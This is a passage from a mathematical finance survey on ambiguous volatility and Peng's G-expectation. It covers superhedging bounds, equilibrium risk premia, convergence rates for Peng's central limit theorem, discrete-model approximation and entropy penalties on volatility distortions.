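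The recursion guarantees dynamic consistency in the sense used so far, provided that the later ranking holds quasi-surely, but a stricter version can fail. For example, suppose a person's endowment has a volatility between 0.15 and 0.25, the worst case is a constant 0.25, and the person can choose between the endowment alone and the endowment plus a bonus received only if volatility up to midyear turns out low. Today the two plans are equally good, because the person receives no bonus in the worst case. At midyear, if volatility has been low, the plan with the bonus is strictly better. Someone who had committed to the endowment alone, as today's preferences permit, would then want to switch.

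High volatility need not be the worst case. Suppose the logarithm of consumption has no drift and an ambiguous volatility, and utility has constant relative risk aversion γ. Epstein and Ji's explicit solution shows that the worst volatility is σ̄ if γ is above 1 and σ̲ if γ is below 1. Low volatility can be worst even for a risk-averse person because, when the drift of the logarithm is fixed, the average level of consumption rises with volatility, and for γ below 1 this gain outweighs the added risk. If the average growth of consumption itself were known instead, σ̄ would be the worst case for every positive γ.

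### Option prices without a perfect hedge

Work on ambiguous volatility in finance predates the G-expectation. In 1995, both Terry Lyons and the team of Marco Avellaneda, Arnon Levy and Antonio Paras studied how to hedge options when the volatility of the underlying asset is known only to lie in a range. They considered payoffs that depend only on the final price. Path-dependent options are much harder. Laurent Denis and Claude Martini developed the quasi-sure approach to handle them, and Peng reached a solution by a different route.

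When volatility is known, a trader can replicate an option exactly by trading the stock and a safe asset, so only one price rules out arbitrage. Exact replication is generally impossible when volatility is ambiguous. The superhedging price is the least initial wealth from which some trading strategy covers the payoff quasi-surely. The subhedging price is the most a buyer can pay and still be sure of not losing money after hedging.

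A call option, the right to buy the stock at a fixed strike price, has a convex payoff, so the two bounds are the Black–Scholes prices, the standard prices for a known volatility, at σ̄ and σ̲. If the stock price and the strike are both 100, the interest rate is zero and the option expires in a year, the bounds are 9.95 and 5.98. If the volatility were known to be 0.2, the price would be 7.97.

The upper bound is enough for the following reason. Let v be the Black–Scholes price at σ̄, let S be the stock price, and let the seller hold v′ shares at every moment. If the actual volatility is σ, the hedged position gains

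½(σ̄² − σ²)S²v″

per unit of time. This is never negative, because v is convex. The accumulated gain is the process K in the earlier decomposition.

The bounds for a portfolio are not the sums of the bounds for its parts. The payoff in the lattice example is a call with strike 0 minus a call with strike 2. On its own, the first call has a value between 0.5 and 1, and the second has a value between 0 and 0.5. A seller who hedged them separately would ask for 1 − 0 = 1, and a buyer would offer 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The bounds for the combined payoff are 0.75 and 0.5. The separate bounds are wider because they combine large steps for one option with small steps for the other on the same path.

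*Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* expresses both bounds through state prices, which convert a payment on a given path into its value today. The state price π satisfies

dπ/π = −r dt − (η/ν) dX

where r is the interest rate, η is the stock's expected excess return divided by its exposure to X, and ν is the rate at which quadratic variation is accumulating. Since ν can be read from the path, π has a definite value in every model without a reference probability. For a single payment F at date T, the superhedging price is Ê[π(T)F] and the subhedging price is −Ê[−π(T)F]. If a perfect hedge exists, the expectation of π(T)F is the same under every model and the two prices coincide. Ambiguity about drift has no such effect, because the Black–Scholes price does not depend on the drift at all.

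### Returns in equilibrium

Hedging bounds can be wide, and they widen further as the range of volatilities grows. Epstein and Ji obtain definite prices by adding a representative investor, who stands for the whole economy and must be willing to consume its output. Let the stock's return respond to X with strength s and consumption growth with strength s_c. If σ is the volatility of X, then with ordinary additive utility the excess return satisfies

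b − r = γ s s_c σ²

in every model. This is the familiar rule that the excess return equals risk aversion times the covariance of the return with consumption, except that the covariance is now ambiguous. If consumption behaves as in the explicit solution and γ is above 1, a second version of the formula evaluates it at the worst case, σ = σ̄. That version has to hold after every history that some model considers possible, including histories that have probability zero in the worst case.

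Take s = 0.2 and s_c = 0.02, and let σ lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so that the stock's volatility ranges from 0.15 to 0.25 as before. The last column uses Chen and Epstein's formula, in which doubt about drift adds κs.

| Risk aversion γ | Excess return, σ = 1 known | Worst case, σ up to 1.25 | Known σ = 1, drift ambiguity κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 per cent | 1.25 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
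| 10 | 4 per cent | 6.25 per cent | 6 per cent |

Ambiguity about volatility multiplies the risk premium, by about 1.56 in this example, so it adds little when the premium is small. Ambiguity about drift adds the same two percentage points regardless of risk aversion. Explaining high stock returns with ambiguous volatility alone therefore still requires considerable risk aversion or volatile consumption.

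The same investor prices options on the economy's output with the Black–Scholes formula at σ̄, whether the payoff is convex or concave, because the worst case depends on the investor's consumption and not on the option. The implied volatility is therefore the highest volatility the investor considers possible. Epstein and Ji connect this with the well-documented tendency of implied volatility to exceed the volatility that later occurs. But in their example every option has the same implied volatility, whereas in real markets it varies with the strike price.

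## Proving that discrete models converge to the G-expectation

Peng constructed the G-expectation directly in continuous time. For a decision maker who works backwards period by period, the one-period test identifies the right generator but does not prove that the chained values converge. One way to prove convergence is to compare these values, step by step, with the solution of the G-heat equation. Another is to show that the discrete probability models approach the continuous-time ones.

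### Independence with a direction

Peng's central limit theorem is about sums of variables X₁, X₂, … that have the same distribution under a sublinear expectation Ê, meaning that for every function φ, Ê[φ(Xᵢ)] is the same for all i. The variables may still follow different probability models. For example, if each Xᵢ equals s or −s with equal probability, with s between 0.15 and 0.25, then s may be 0.15 in one period and 0.25 in the next.

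A variable Y is independent of X in Peng's sense if, for every suitable function f,

Ê[f(X, Y)] = Ê[ g(X) ],  where g(x) = Ê[f(x, Y)]

The set of models for Y is then the same for every value of X, but the imaginary opponent can see X before choosing a model for Y.

The order of independence matters. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be s or −s with equal probability, where an opponent chooses s to be 1 or 2. A contract pays XY². If Y is independent of X, the opponent can choose s after seeing X. Choosing s = 2 when X = 1 and s = 1 when X = −1 gives the highest expected payment, ½·4 − ½·1 = 1.5. If instead X is independent of Y, the opponent must choose s before X is drawn, and the expected payment is zero for either choice. Since the two kinds of independence give different values, they cannot both hold for this pair.

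Huang and Liang (2019) mention in *A monotone scheme for G-equations with application to the explicit convergence rate* that independence is rarely symmetric. Outside ordinary probability, two variables can each be independent of the other only if one is trivial or both are maximally distributed. A maximally distributed variable carries no risk, only an unknown value in a known set.

In the theorem, each Xᵢ₊₁ is independent of (X₁, …, Xᵢ), so the direction is that of time. The set of models is rectangular, and the highest expected payoff follows from a backward recursion:

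v(1, x) = φ(x),  v(k/n, x) = sup E[v((k + 1)/n, x + ξ/√n)]

The supremum runs over the permitted models for one step ξ. Krylov (2018), in *On Shige Peng's central limit theorem*, states the whole theorem in terms of this recursion, using only ordinary probability. The recursion is the chained preference the subject starts from, V(t) = I[V(t + Δ)], with the highest expectation as the one-step rule I.

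### Peng's central limit theorem

Peng (2006), in *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem under Nonlinear Expectations*, proved the first version. Suppose there is no doubt about the mean, so that Ê[X₁] = Ê[−X₁] = 0. Let σ̄² be the highest mean of X₁² and σ̲² the lowest, and let some moment slightly above the second be finite. Then

Ê[φ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n)] → Ê[φ(ξ)]

for every continuous φ that grows at most linearly, where ξ is G-normal with the same two variances.

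The steps affect the limit only through their range of volatilities. Coin-toss steps and normal steps lead to the same G-expectation if both have volatilities from 0.15 to 0.25. The limit of the chained semideviation, by contrast, depended on the shape of the steps' distribution.

Peng's later paper, *A New Central Limit Theorem under Sublinear Expectations* (2008), adds terms Yᵢ/n whose mean may be ambiguous, so the limit can include ambiguity about drift as well as volatility. The two may be linked, as in an option model where the logarithm of the price has drift r − σ²/2, so that ambiguity about σ also makes the drift ambiguous. Huang and Liang handle this by setting Y = r − X²/2. The survey *From classical to modern central limit theorems* (2024) describes a different approach by Chen, Epstein and their co-authors, who begin with a set of probability measures rather than a nonlinear expectation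 and treat ambiguity about means and about variances separately.

The proof replaces continuous time by discrete steps, one at a time. Let u(t, x) solve the G-heat equation with payoff φ and time t to go. Replacing one piece of length 1/n changes the value by the highest expectation of

u(t, x + X/√n) − u(t + 1/n, x)

A Taylor expansion turns this into u′X/√n + u″X²/(2n) − (1/n)∂u/∂t plus a remainder. The term in u′ has mean zero under every model. The highest mean of u″X²/2 is G(u″), which equals ∂u/∂t, so these terms cancel. Earlier steps do not magnify the remainder, because changing a payoff by at most ε changes its highest expectation by at most ε.

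There are n remainders, so each has to be smaller than order 1/n. Their size depends on how much u″ can change over a distance of X/√n. If |u″(x) − u″(y)| is at most C|x − y|^γ for some γ between 0 and 1, each remainder is of order n^(−1−γ/2), and their sum is of order n^(−γ/2). Establishing this smoothness of u″ is the hard part of the proof. Peng took it from the theory of fully nonlinear parabolic equations, and remarks that his proof is short for that reason.

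### How fast the values converge

Peng's proof gave no explicit rate of convergence. Two 2017 papers supplied rates using Stein's method, a standard way of bounding the error of normal approximations. *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) also represented the G-normal distribution within an ordinary probability space. Song's *Normal Approximation by Stein's Method under Sublinear Expectations* (2017) obtained the rate n^(−γ/2) but did not specify γ, which, as Krylov observes, apparently tends to zero as σ̲ does.

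Krylov avoided the regularity theory by smoothing u over distances of about ε. For a Lipschitz payoff, this changes u by order ε. The smoothed function can have large derivatives, so the Taylor remainders add up to order ε⁻²n^(−1/2). The two errors are equal when ε = n^(−1/6), which gives a convergence rate of n^(−1/6). If the steps have zero third moments and bounded fourth moments, the remainders fall to order ε⁻³n⁻¹ and the rate improves to n^(−1/4). Fair coin tosses of ambiguous size meet this condition. Both rates hold even if σ̲ is zero.

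Huang and Liang treat the recursion as a numerical scheme for the equation. They obtain a convergence rate of n^(−β/6) when |φ(x) − φ(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^β. They were also the first to give an explicit constant in the error bound. Blessing and colleagues obtain the exponents 1/6 and 1/4 by studying the one-step rule directly. Their argument extends to convex expectations, which include penalties on models, although convergence can then be slower.

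*A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1 + log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem* (Song, 2026) gives the fastest rate so far. The bound applies to one-dimensional sums with σ̲ above zero, a finite third moment and a bounded Lipschitz payoff.

| Result | Main conditions | Order of the error bound | Increase in n that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, 2017 | σ̲ > 0 | n^(−γ/2), γ below 1 | More than 4-fold |
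| Krylov | σ̲ may be 0 | n^(−1/6) | 64-fold |
| Krylov | σ̲ may be 0, third moments zero | n^(−1/4) | 16-fold |
| Huang and Liang, β = 1 | σ̲ may be 0, drift may be ambiguous | n^(−1/6) | 64-fold |
| Song, 2026 | One dimension, σ̲ > 0 | (1 + log n)/√n | Somewhat more than 4-fold |

Song's improvement comes from showing that u″ is Lipschitz, the case γ = 1. The size of u′ is at most L, the largest slope of the payoff. Differentiating the G-heat equation shows that u′ solves an ordinary heat equation whose coefficient varies between σ̲²/2 and σ̄²/2. In one dimension, two diffusions with this coefficient that start at nearby points x and y and are driven by opposite noise meet before time t, except with a probability of order |x − y|/√t. After meeting, they can move together, so u′ differs between x and y by at most order L|x − y|/√t, which bounds u″ by order L/√t.

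The time derivative ∂u/∂t equals G(u″), so it has a bound of the same order, and it solves the same heat equation. Applying the argument again, this time to ∂u/∂t, bounds its slope by order L/t. Since σ̲ is positive, the inverse of G magnifies differences by at most a constant factor, so the slope of u″ is also bounded by order L/t.

With time t left, a Taylor remainder is then of order n^(−3/2)/t. Adding these remainders up from t = 1/n to t = 1 gives a total of order log n/√n. The bound is useless at t = 0, so Song treats the last step separately. The payoff changes by at most L times the size of that step, which is of order 1/√n.

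Solutions are not smoother than this in general. Song gives a wave-shaped payoff whose solution is known exactly because the wave keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor e^(−t/2). The volatility is σ̲ on the concave crests and σ̄ on the convex troughs. Where a crest meets a trough, the third derivative jumps from 1/σ̲² to 1/σ̄², or from 44 to 16 with volatilities of 0.15 and 0.25.

No error bound that holds for all payoffs with a given maximum slope can shrink faster than 1/√n, even without ambiguity. After n fair coin tosses that each pay ±1, the sum divided by √n lies on a grid with spacing 2/√n. If the payoff is the distance to the nearest grid point, its expected value is zero in the discrete model but about 1/(2√n) under the normal distribution. Song's rate can therefore improve by at most the logarithmic factor.

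Krylov conjectured that n^(−1/4) is essentially the best rate under his conditions, but his example does not support this. Each step in the example is 1 or −1, with probability 1/√n each, and zero otherwise. About 2√n of the n steps are nonzero, which is enough for the ordinary central limit theorem to apply. For his payoff |x|, the discrete value and its normal approximation are both of order n^(−1/4), but their difference is only of order n^(−3/4).

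The explicit constants are too large for the bounds to serve as error estimates. For tosses of size 0.15 to 0.25 and a payoff of slope 1, the discrete value and its limit cannot differ by more than 0.5. Song's bound is 0.46 after 10,000 tosses and 0.07 after a million. Huang and Liang's bound, which they describe as not sharp, falls below 0.5 only after more than 10²² tosses. Actual errors can be far smaller. For example, the highest expected value of |X| after 10,000 tosses is within 0.00001 of its limit of 0.199.

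### Convergence of the models

Many payoffs depend on the whole path, such as the highest price reached during the year. *Weak Approximation of G-Expectations* proves convergence for these payoffs without using Peng's central limit theorem. Its discrete models are martingale laws, which are probability models for paths of n steps in which the expected next change is always zero. With one quantity and a horizon of one year, the only other condition is that every squared increment lies between σ̲²/n and σ̄²/n. The range of variances has to shrink like 1/n because the variances of the n increments add up to the year's variance.

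The increments need not be independent, and the upward and downward moves may differ in size. For example, before scaling by 1/√n, a step may be 0.25 upwards with probability 0.375 or 0.15 downwards with probability 0.625. Its mean is zero and its variance is 0.0375, the product of the two sizes.

Straight lines join the points of each discrete path, so that discrete and continuous paths can be compared. Theorem 2.2 of the paper is that, for every continuous payoff F that grows no faster than a power of the path's largest absolute value,

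highest E[F] over the n-step models → Ê[F]

Continuity here means that paths which stay close together at all dates have similar payoffs.

The proof begins with a bound on moments. There is a constant K such that, in every model and for every n,

E|X(t) − X(s)|⁴ ≤ K(t − s)²

This makes the models tight, which means that any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges in distribution to a model with continuous paths. The fourth moment is needed because a bound on the second does not rule out jumps. If jumps of size 1 arrive at rate λ and are equally likely to go up or down, the second moment over a short period from s to t is λ(t − s), the same as for a diffusion with variance λ per unit of time. But the fourth moment is also about λ(t − s), which is much larger than (t − s)².

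Next, Dolinsky and colleagues show that any such limit belongs to the continuous-time set. It is a martingale because the moment bounds prevent rare extreme paths from shifting the mean in the limit. In the discrete models, the expected squared change between s and t, given the path up to s, lies between σ̲²(t − s) and σ̄²(t − s), up to rounding of the dates. The same bounds hold in the limit for all s and t, so the volatility stays between σ̲ and σ̄.

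For the discrete models to converge to the G-expectation, the set of variances has to be convex. Suppose the proposed continuous-time set permitted only the volatilities 0.15 and 0.25. A discrete model that alternates between them at every step tends to a constant variance of (0.0225 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.0425, or a volatility of 0.206. The limit has to include such models, even though their volatility is neither of the permitted values.

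These two steps show that the limit of the discrete values is at most Ê[F]. For each n, we choose a model whose expected payoff is close to the highest. Some subsequence of these models converges to a permitted model, and since F is continuous, the expected payoffs along it converge to the expected payoff under that permitted model.

The opposite inequality requires approximating the continuous-time models by discrete ones. Dolinsky and colleagues start with models whose volatility is a continuous function of the date and of the past of a Brownian motion. They replace the Brownian motion with a coin-tossing walk and multiply each toss by the volatility computed from the earlier tosses. These discrete models satisfy the conditions and converge to the chosen continuous-time model. Mixtures of these special continuous-time models come arbitrarily close to every permitted model. Since a mixture's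 expected payoff cannot exceed that of its best component, the highest expected payoff over the special models equals the highest over all permitted models.

The smaller discrete set, in which volatility depends only on past coin tosses, therefore has the same limit as the full set. If volatility is never zero, each model in the smaller set is complete, meaning that trading can replicate every payoff. The gap between the hedging bounds then arises because the trader does not know which model applies, even though every payoff can be hedged within each one.

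### Payoffs that the limit misjudges

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the path has infinite variation, meaning its upward and downward movements add up to an infinite distance, and 0 otherwise. If σ̲ is positive, the path has infinite variation with probability one under every continuous-time model, so the G-expectation of the payoff is 1. A discrete path with n steps covers a distance of at most σ̄√n, which is finite, so the discrete value is 0 for every n.

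The theorem does not apply because the payoff is discontinuous. A path made of straight lines can follow a Brownian path as closely as one likes and still have a different payoff. The example also shows that quasi-sure equality is not enough for convergence. Under the continuous-time models, this contract is indistinguishable from a sure payment of 1, and it belongs to the class of payoffs for which Peng's G-expectation is defined. Dolinsky and colleagues therefore prove convergence for a smaller class of payoffs, whose approximations must also be good under all the discrete models.

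The same difficulty affects a contract that traders might want, one that pays the quadratic variation of the path. A path made of straight lines has zero quadratic variation, so the contract is worth nothing in every discrete model when the points are joined this way. In the limit, its value lies between 0.0225 and 0.0625. Defining the discrete payoff as the sum of squared increments fixes this, because the contract's value then has the same bounds for every n.

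The discrete values can converge even when the payoff is discontinuous. A bet that pays 1 if X ends above its starting point is discontinuous only at paths that end exactly there. If σ̲ is above zero, the set of these paths is polar, so the discrete values converge. If σ̲ were zero, the opponent could hold X at its starting point all year, and it would matter whether the bet pays on a tie.

### Convergence of the uncertainty sets

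Criens (2024), in *Robust Market Convergence*, proves that the sets of discrete models converge to the set of continuous-time models, not only their highest expected values. The sets converge in the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any model in either set lies from the other set. It follows that the highest and lowest expected values of every bounded continuous payoff also converge.

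The drift and volatility may now depend on the current position x. A parameter λ in a compact set Λ describes what the decision maker doubts, and each λ gives a distribution for the next move. Criens requires three things as Δ goes to zero:

- the mean of the move, divided by Δ, tends to a drift b(λ, x);
- the mean of its square, divided by Δ, tends to a variance a(λ, x);
- for every ε > 0, the probability of a move larger than ε, divided by Δ, tends to zero.

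The two means exclude moves larger than 1. For a single model without ambiguity, these are Stroock and Varadhan's classical conditions for a Markov chain to converge to a diffusion. In the robust version, the means and mean squares must converge uniformly in λ and, on bounded regions, in x, while the bound on large moves must hold uniformly everywhere. For technical reasons, the discrete model must also describe the driving noise alongside X, and the pair must satisfy the conditions jointly.

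A fixed band for the probability of an upward move violates the requirement on means, and the jumps with probability r²Δ that martingale transport allows when p = 2 violate the requirement on large moves.

The permitted pairs (b, a) in the limit must form a convex set at each x, for the reason illustrated by the alternating volatilities. The discrete sets don't have to be convex, which is useful because the sets from realistic trees never are. For example, a mixture of a toss for ±0.15 and a toss for ±0.25 has four outcomes instead of two. Convergence of the sets also requires the drift and volatility to be Lipschitz in x, with the same constant for every λ.

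The result leads to a simple calculation of the superhedging price. Ambiguity about drift drops out, as it did for options before. For a payoff ℓ(X(T)), one starts from J = ℓ and repeatedly replaces J(x) by

½ max over λ of { J(x + σ(λ, x)√Δ) + J(x − σ(λ, x)√Δ) }

In Criens's numerical test, the variance at x can be any power of x between x and x², with x cut off below 1 and above 30. The payoff is a capped call option. The prices computed with 1,000 and 1,200 steps are almost identical on a graph.

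This recursion computes the price in the continuous-time market. Proving that hedging prices in a sequence of discrete markets converge to this price takes a separate argument, because the usual theorem linking hedging prices to worst-case expectations assumes convex sets of models. Criens adapts the theorem's proof to binomial trees with ambiguous step sizes and shows that the prices converge. A seller who accepts some risk instead of superhedging perfectly can charge less. *Discrete approximation of risk-based prices under volatility uncertainty* (2024) derives a continuous-time limit for such prices and shows that the G-expectation is an upper bound for them if trading is unrestricted.

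### A checklist for a proposed limit

State-dependent volatility can prevent convergence even without ambiguity. Suppose the volatility at x is |x|^(1/4). On a tree that starts at 0, every step has size zero, so X never moves. In continuous time, X stays at 0 in one model with this volatility but leaves 0 in others. The tree cannot approximate those other models, and the equation ∂u/∂t = ½|x|^(1/2)u″ has more than one solution. Criens's Lipschitz condition rules this case out because the slope of |x|^(1/4) is infinite at 0.

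A proof that compares sets of models needs the first five conditions in the table. A proof through the limiting equation needs the right scaling, a payoff for which the equation is solvable, and uniqueness of the solution. Barles and Souganidis showed that a consistent, stable and monotone scheme then converges if uniqueness takes the form of a comparison principle, which means that a solution that starts higher stays higher.

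| Condition | What to verify | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and variance of a step, divided by Δ, have finite limits | A fixed band for the probability of an upward move |
| Tightness | Large moves become rare faster than Δ, in all models at once | Jumps of size 1 with probability r²Δ per step |
| Closedness | Every limit of discrete models belongs to the proposed set | Only the volatilities 0.15 and 0.25 are permitted |
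| Approximation from below | Discrete models come close to every model in the proposed set | Volatility \|x\|^(1/4) on a tree that starts at 0 |
| Continuity of the payoff | Its discontinuities form a polar event | Quadratic variation of a path made of straight lines |
| Uniqueness | The limiting equation has one solution for each payoff | Volatility \|x\|^(1/4) again |

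## Penalising volatility distortions instead of bounding them

With a volatility range from 0.15 to 0.25, the G-expectation gives full weight to a volatility of 0.25 and none to 0.26. Peter G. Hansen (not the Lars Peter Hansen of the multiplier preference) replaces this cutoff, in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, with a variational preference that penalises changes in volatility. The difficulty is that relative entropy, the usual penalty, is infinite for such changes in continuous time.

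### Distorting a distribution around a fixed mean

Peter Hansen begins with a single period. The decision maker trusts some features of the benchmark P and doubts the rest. An imaginary opponent chooses a likelihood ratio M and incurs a penalty of θ times relative entropy, but has to leave the trusted features alone. If the decision maker trusts only that a shock ε has mean zero, a plan with utility U is worth

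V = min { E^P[M U] + θ E^P[M log M] : E^P[M] = 1, E^P[M ε] = 0 }

He calls these moment-constrained variational preferences. Without the condition on ε, this is the multiplier preference, whose worst model shifts probability towards outcomes with low utility and so usually lowers the mean. With the condition, the worst M is proportional to

exp(−U/θ − ℓε)

where the constant ℓ brings the mean back to zero. If U is concave, this puts extra weight on outcomes far from the mean on both sides, and the decision maker acts as if the shock were more dispersed.

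His first example is an investor with quadratic utility −½(W − 1)² of final wealth W and no initial wealth. The investor knows that a stock's mean excess return is 0.1 but doubts the benchmark variance of 0.5. Without ambiguity the best holding is 0.196 units. With θ = 0.01 the worst-case variance is about 0.99, and the holding falls to 0.100. As θ tends to zero, so does the holding, but it stays positive however strong the ambiguity aversion, unlike the holding under κ-ignorance.

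### What one step costs

In the dynamic model, X moves by bΔ + σε in each period, where ε is normal with mean zero and variance Δ. Over a short period, next period's value is nearly quadratic in ε, and the condition on the mean cancels the linear part. The distorted shock is then again normal with mean zero. The opponent's only choice is the factor ν by which to multiply its standard deviation, and the log likelihood ratio is

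log M = −½ log ν² + ε²/(2Δ) − ε²/(2ν²Δ)

Under the distorted model ε² has mean ν²Δ, so the relative entropy of one step is

½(ν² − 1 − log ν²)

The penalty per step does not depend on the step length. Raising volatility from 0.20 to 0.24 (ν² = 1.44) adds 0.038 to the penalty in every step, or about 9.5 over 252 trading days with one step per day.

The damage that the opponent can do in one step is only of order Δ. If the penalty θ stays fixed, the best ν² therefore differs from 1 by an amount of order Δ, and the deduction for ambiguity is of order Δ² and vanishes. Peter Hansen sets

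θ(Δ) = θΔ

which is the scaling that Hansen and Miao used for penalties on the prior. A year at ν² = 1.44 then costs 0.038θ however many steps it has.

Under this scaling, changes in drift carry almost no penalty. A drift change of σh has relative entropy h²/2 over a year, but the penalty is only θΔ times that amount, which tends to zero as Δ → 0 for any h. Without the restriction that keeps the opponent from changing the mean, the worst drift for the payoff X(1) would be about −10 a year with σ = 0.2, θ = 1 and daily steps.

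For example, suppose X starts at 0 with no drift and σ = 0.2, and a cautious seller must pay X(1)². The benchmark value is 0.04. The table gives the seller's lowest acceptable price for three versions of the penalty, all equal to 0.1 in the annual model.

| Steps per year | Penalty 0.1, mean fixed | Penalty 0.1Δ, mean fixed | Penalty 0.1Δ, mean free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0805 | 0.0805 | 0.0805 |
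| 12 | 0.0414 | 0.0805 | infinite |
| 252 | 0.0401 | 0.0805 | infinite |

Someone who also doubts the drift needs a separate penalty for it, with a coefficient that does not shrink. Peter Hansen leaves such combinations to future work.

### The limiting equation and its breakdown point

For a payoff at date T and no consumption before then, the limiting value solves

∂V/∂t + bV′ + min over ν { ½σ²ν²V″ + (θ/2)(ν² − 1 − log ν²) } = 0

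Setting the derivative with respect to ν² to zero gives the worst case

ν² = θ/(θ + σ²V″)

and the minimum is (θ/2) log(1 + σ²V″/θ). This expression replaces the usual ½σ²V″ and approaches it as θ grows. The worst volatility is above the benchmark where V is concave and below it where V is convex.

If V″ falls to −θ/σ², the denominator is zero and there is no finite worst-case volatility. For large ν, both the damage and the penalty grow in proportion to ν², so once the damage grows faster, the opponent gains by raising ν without limit. The scaled smooth preference broke down similarly when the prior over drifts had a fat lower tail.

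Peter Hansen obtains the G-expectation from the same problem by changing only the penalty. The new penalty is zero if ν lies between σ̲/σ and σ̄/σ, and infinite otherwise. The table compares the two penalties for σ = 0.2, with θ = 0.1 for the original penalty and a volatility range from 0.15 to 0.25 for the new one. The deductions are per year, relative to the benchmark.

| V″ | Worst volatility, entropy penalty | Deduction | Worst volatility, fixed range | Deduction |
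|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.0032 | 0.15 | 0.0088 |
| −0.5 | 0.224 | 0.0012 | 0.25 | 0.0056 |
| −1 | 0.258 | 0.0055 | 0.25 | 0.0113 |
| −2 | 0.447 | 0.0405 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| −2.5 | infinite | infinite | 0.25 | 0.0281 |

With a fixed range, the deduction is proportional to the curvature. With the entropy penalty, it is roughly proportional to the square of the curvature when the curvature is small, so the price per contract rises with the size of the trade. Under the entropy penalty, the seller of X(1)² asks 0.026 for half a contract and 0.081 for a whole one, and will not sell 1.25 contracts at any price. Under the fixed range, the prices for the same three quantities are 0.031, 0.063 and 0.078.

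Peter Hansen calls his derivation of the limit heuristic. He assumes that the value functions are smooth and approximates them by quadratic functions over each step, without showing that the total error vanishes in the limit. The opponent's choice also changes, from a probability model in discrete time to the volatility of a controlled process in the limit. Peng and others had proved that these two descriptions are equivalent for the G-expectation. Hansen does not extend their results to his penalty and works with the control problem directly.

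### Specific relative entropy

Nina Gantert had divided relative entropy by the number of steps thirty years earlier, in a 1991 thesis on large deviations of Brownian motion. Let H_n(Q|P) be the relative entropy between two models for an observer who sees the path only at the dates 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The specific relative entropy is

h(Q|P) = lim H_n(Q|P)/n

If the volatilities of two Brownian motions differ by a factor ν, each of the n steps contributes ½(ν² − 1 − log ν²) to H_n, so h equals this amount. A bounded change of drift adds only a bounded amount to H_n, so its contribution to H_n/n vanishes as n grows.

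Now let Q be any continuous martingale, let Σ(t) be the rate at which its quadratic variation grows, and let P be standard Brownian motion. Gantert conjectured that

h(Q|P) = ½ E^Q ∫₀¹ (Σ − 1 − log Σ) dt

With Σ = ν², the right-hand side equals the penalty in the limiting control problem divided by θ. Where the conjecture holds, this penalty is therefore θ times the specific relative entropy.

Gantert proved that h is at least as large as the integral, and Hans Föllmer extended the inequality to martingales whose quadratic variation has no well-defined rate. Equality is harder to prove. Backhoff-Veraguas and Unterberger (2023), in *On the specific relative entropy between martingale diffusions on the line*, proved it for driftless diffusions whose volatility depends only on the current position. The volatility must be twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, and bounded away from zero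 and infinity. The benchmark may be another diffusion of this kind, in which case Σ is the ratio of the two variances. Earlier proofs covered only special cases such as geometric Brownian motion and volatilities that depend on time alone. The theorem does not cover the worst-case volatility for a payoff at a fixed date, because that volatility generally depends on both time and position.

The conjecture is false in general. Backhoff-Veraguas and Beiglböck (2023), in *The Most Exciting Game*, considered the price in a prediction market, which starts between 0 and 1 and ends at 0 or 1. Under Brownian motion the final value is 0 or 1 with probability zero, so H_n is infinite for every n. The integral can still be finite, and its smallest value for a price that starts at ½ is log π − 3/8, or about 0.77. They therefore define specific relative entropy as the integral.

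Backhoff and Bellotto (2024), in *Multidimensional Specific Relative Entropy Between Continuous Martingales*, give a better reason for that choice. They prove that the integral is the largest convex and lower semicontinuous function of Q that never exceeds h. Replacing h with the integral therefore does not change the minimum of expected payoff plus penalty when the payoff is bounded and continuous, so the failure of the conjecture does not affect the valuation of such payoffs. Their results also cover several quantities, with ½(trace Σ − d − log det Σ) as the integrand in d dimensions, so the penalty can also represent a decision maker's doubts about correlations.

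### How much of the limit has a proof

A hedging problem supplies a convergence theorem for part of Peter Hansen's model. In *Scaling Limits for Exponential Hedging in the Brownian Framework* (Dolinsky and Zhang, 2025), a trader has sold a payoff f(S(1)) on a stock that follows Brownian motion with a constant drift. The trader can rebalance only at n equally spaced dates and has exponential utility with risk aversion n. Let Y be the stock's move in one period, scaled to have variance 1, and let φ(Y) be n times the liability at the next date. The trader chooses a position γ, and a standard duality result gives

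min over γ of log E^P[exp(φ(Y) − γY)] = max { E^Q[φ(Y)] − R(Q‖P) : E^Q[Y] = 0 }

The condition on the mean arises because the trader can trade freely and could profit from any drift the opponent gave the stock. If the benchmark drift is zero, the right-hand side is the mean-constrained entropy problem with θ = 1 and Δ = 1/n, from a seller's point of view.

Dolinsky and Zhang prove that the trader's certainty equivalents converge to

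max over Σ of E[ f(S(0) + ∫ √Σ dB) − ½ ∫ (Σ − 1 − log Σ) dt ]

The heuristic derivation predicts this limit. The payoff must be bounded and lower semicontinuous, so it may jump but must take the lower value at the jump. Outside some bounded region, it must also be smooth, with a bounded slope and a curvature that stays below 1 by a fixed margin. In the paper's units, 1 is the breakdown point θ/σ². Put options and capped calls meet these conditions.

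Results for path-dependent payoffs are less settled. Cohen and Dolinsky (2021) treated these payoffs for a single stock in *A Scaling Limit for Utility Indifference Prices in the Discretized Bachelier Model*, but Dolinsky and Zhang report that the proof of the upper bound was incomplete and relied on an artificial extra term in the hedging problem.

Within the bounded region the payoff may curve more sharply than the breakdown point allows, or even jump. Its price remains finite because the payoff is bounded. Dolinsky and Zhang show that f can be replaced by the smallest function above it whose curvature never exceeds 1. For σ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1 the maximum curvature is 2.5. Suppose a seller must pay 1 if X ends above 0, and X is at −0.4 an instant before the end. The benchmark value is practically zero, yet the seller still asks for 0.31. The opponent can raise volatility enough in the remaining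 instant that X ends just above 0 with probability 0.55 and near −0.89 otherwise. This requires a variance of 0.198, and however short the instant, the penalty is θ/(2σ²) = 1.25 per unit of variance, or 0.25 in total. That leaves 0.31 of the expected payment of 0.55. A decision maker with this penalty therefore guards against near-jumps in X. With a fixed range of volatilities, the seller's price would go to zero as the end approached.

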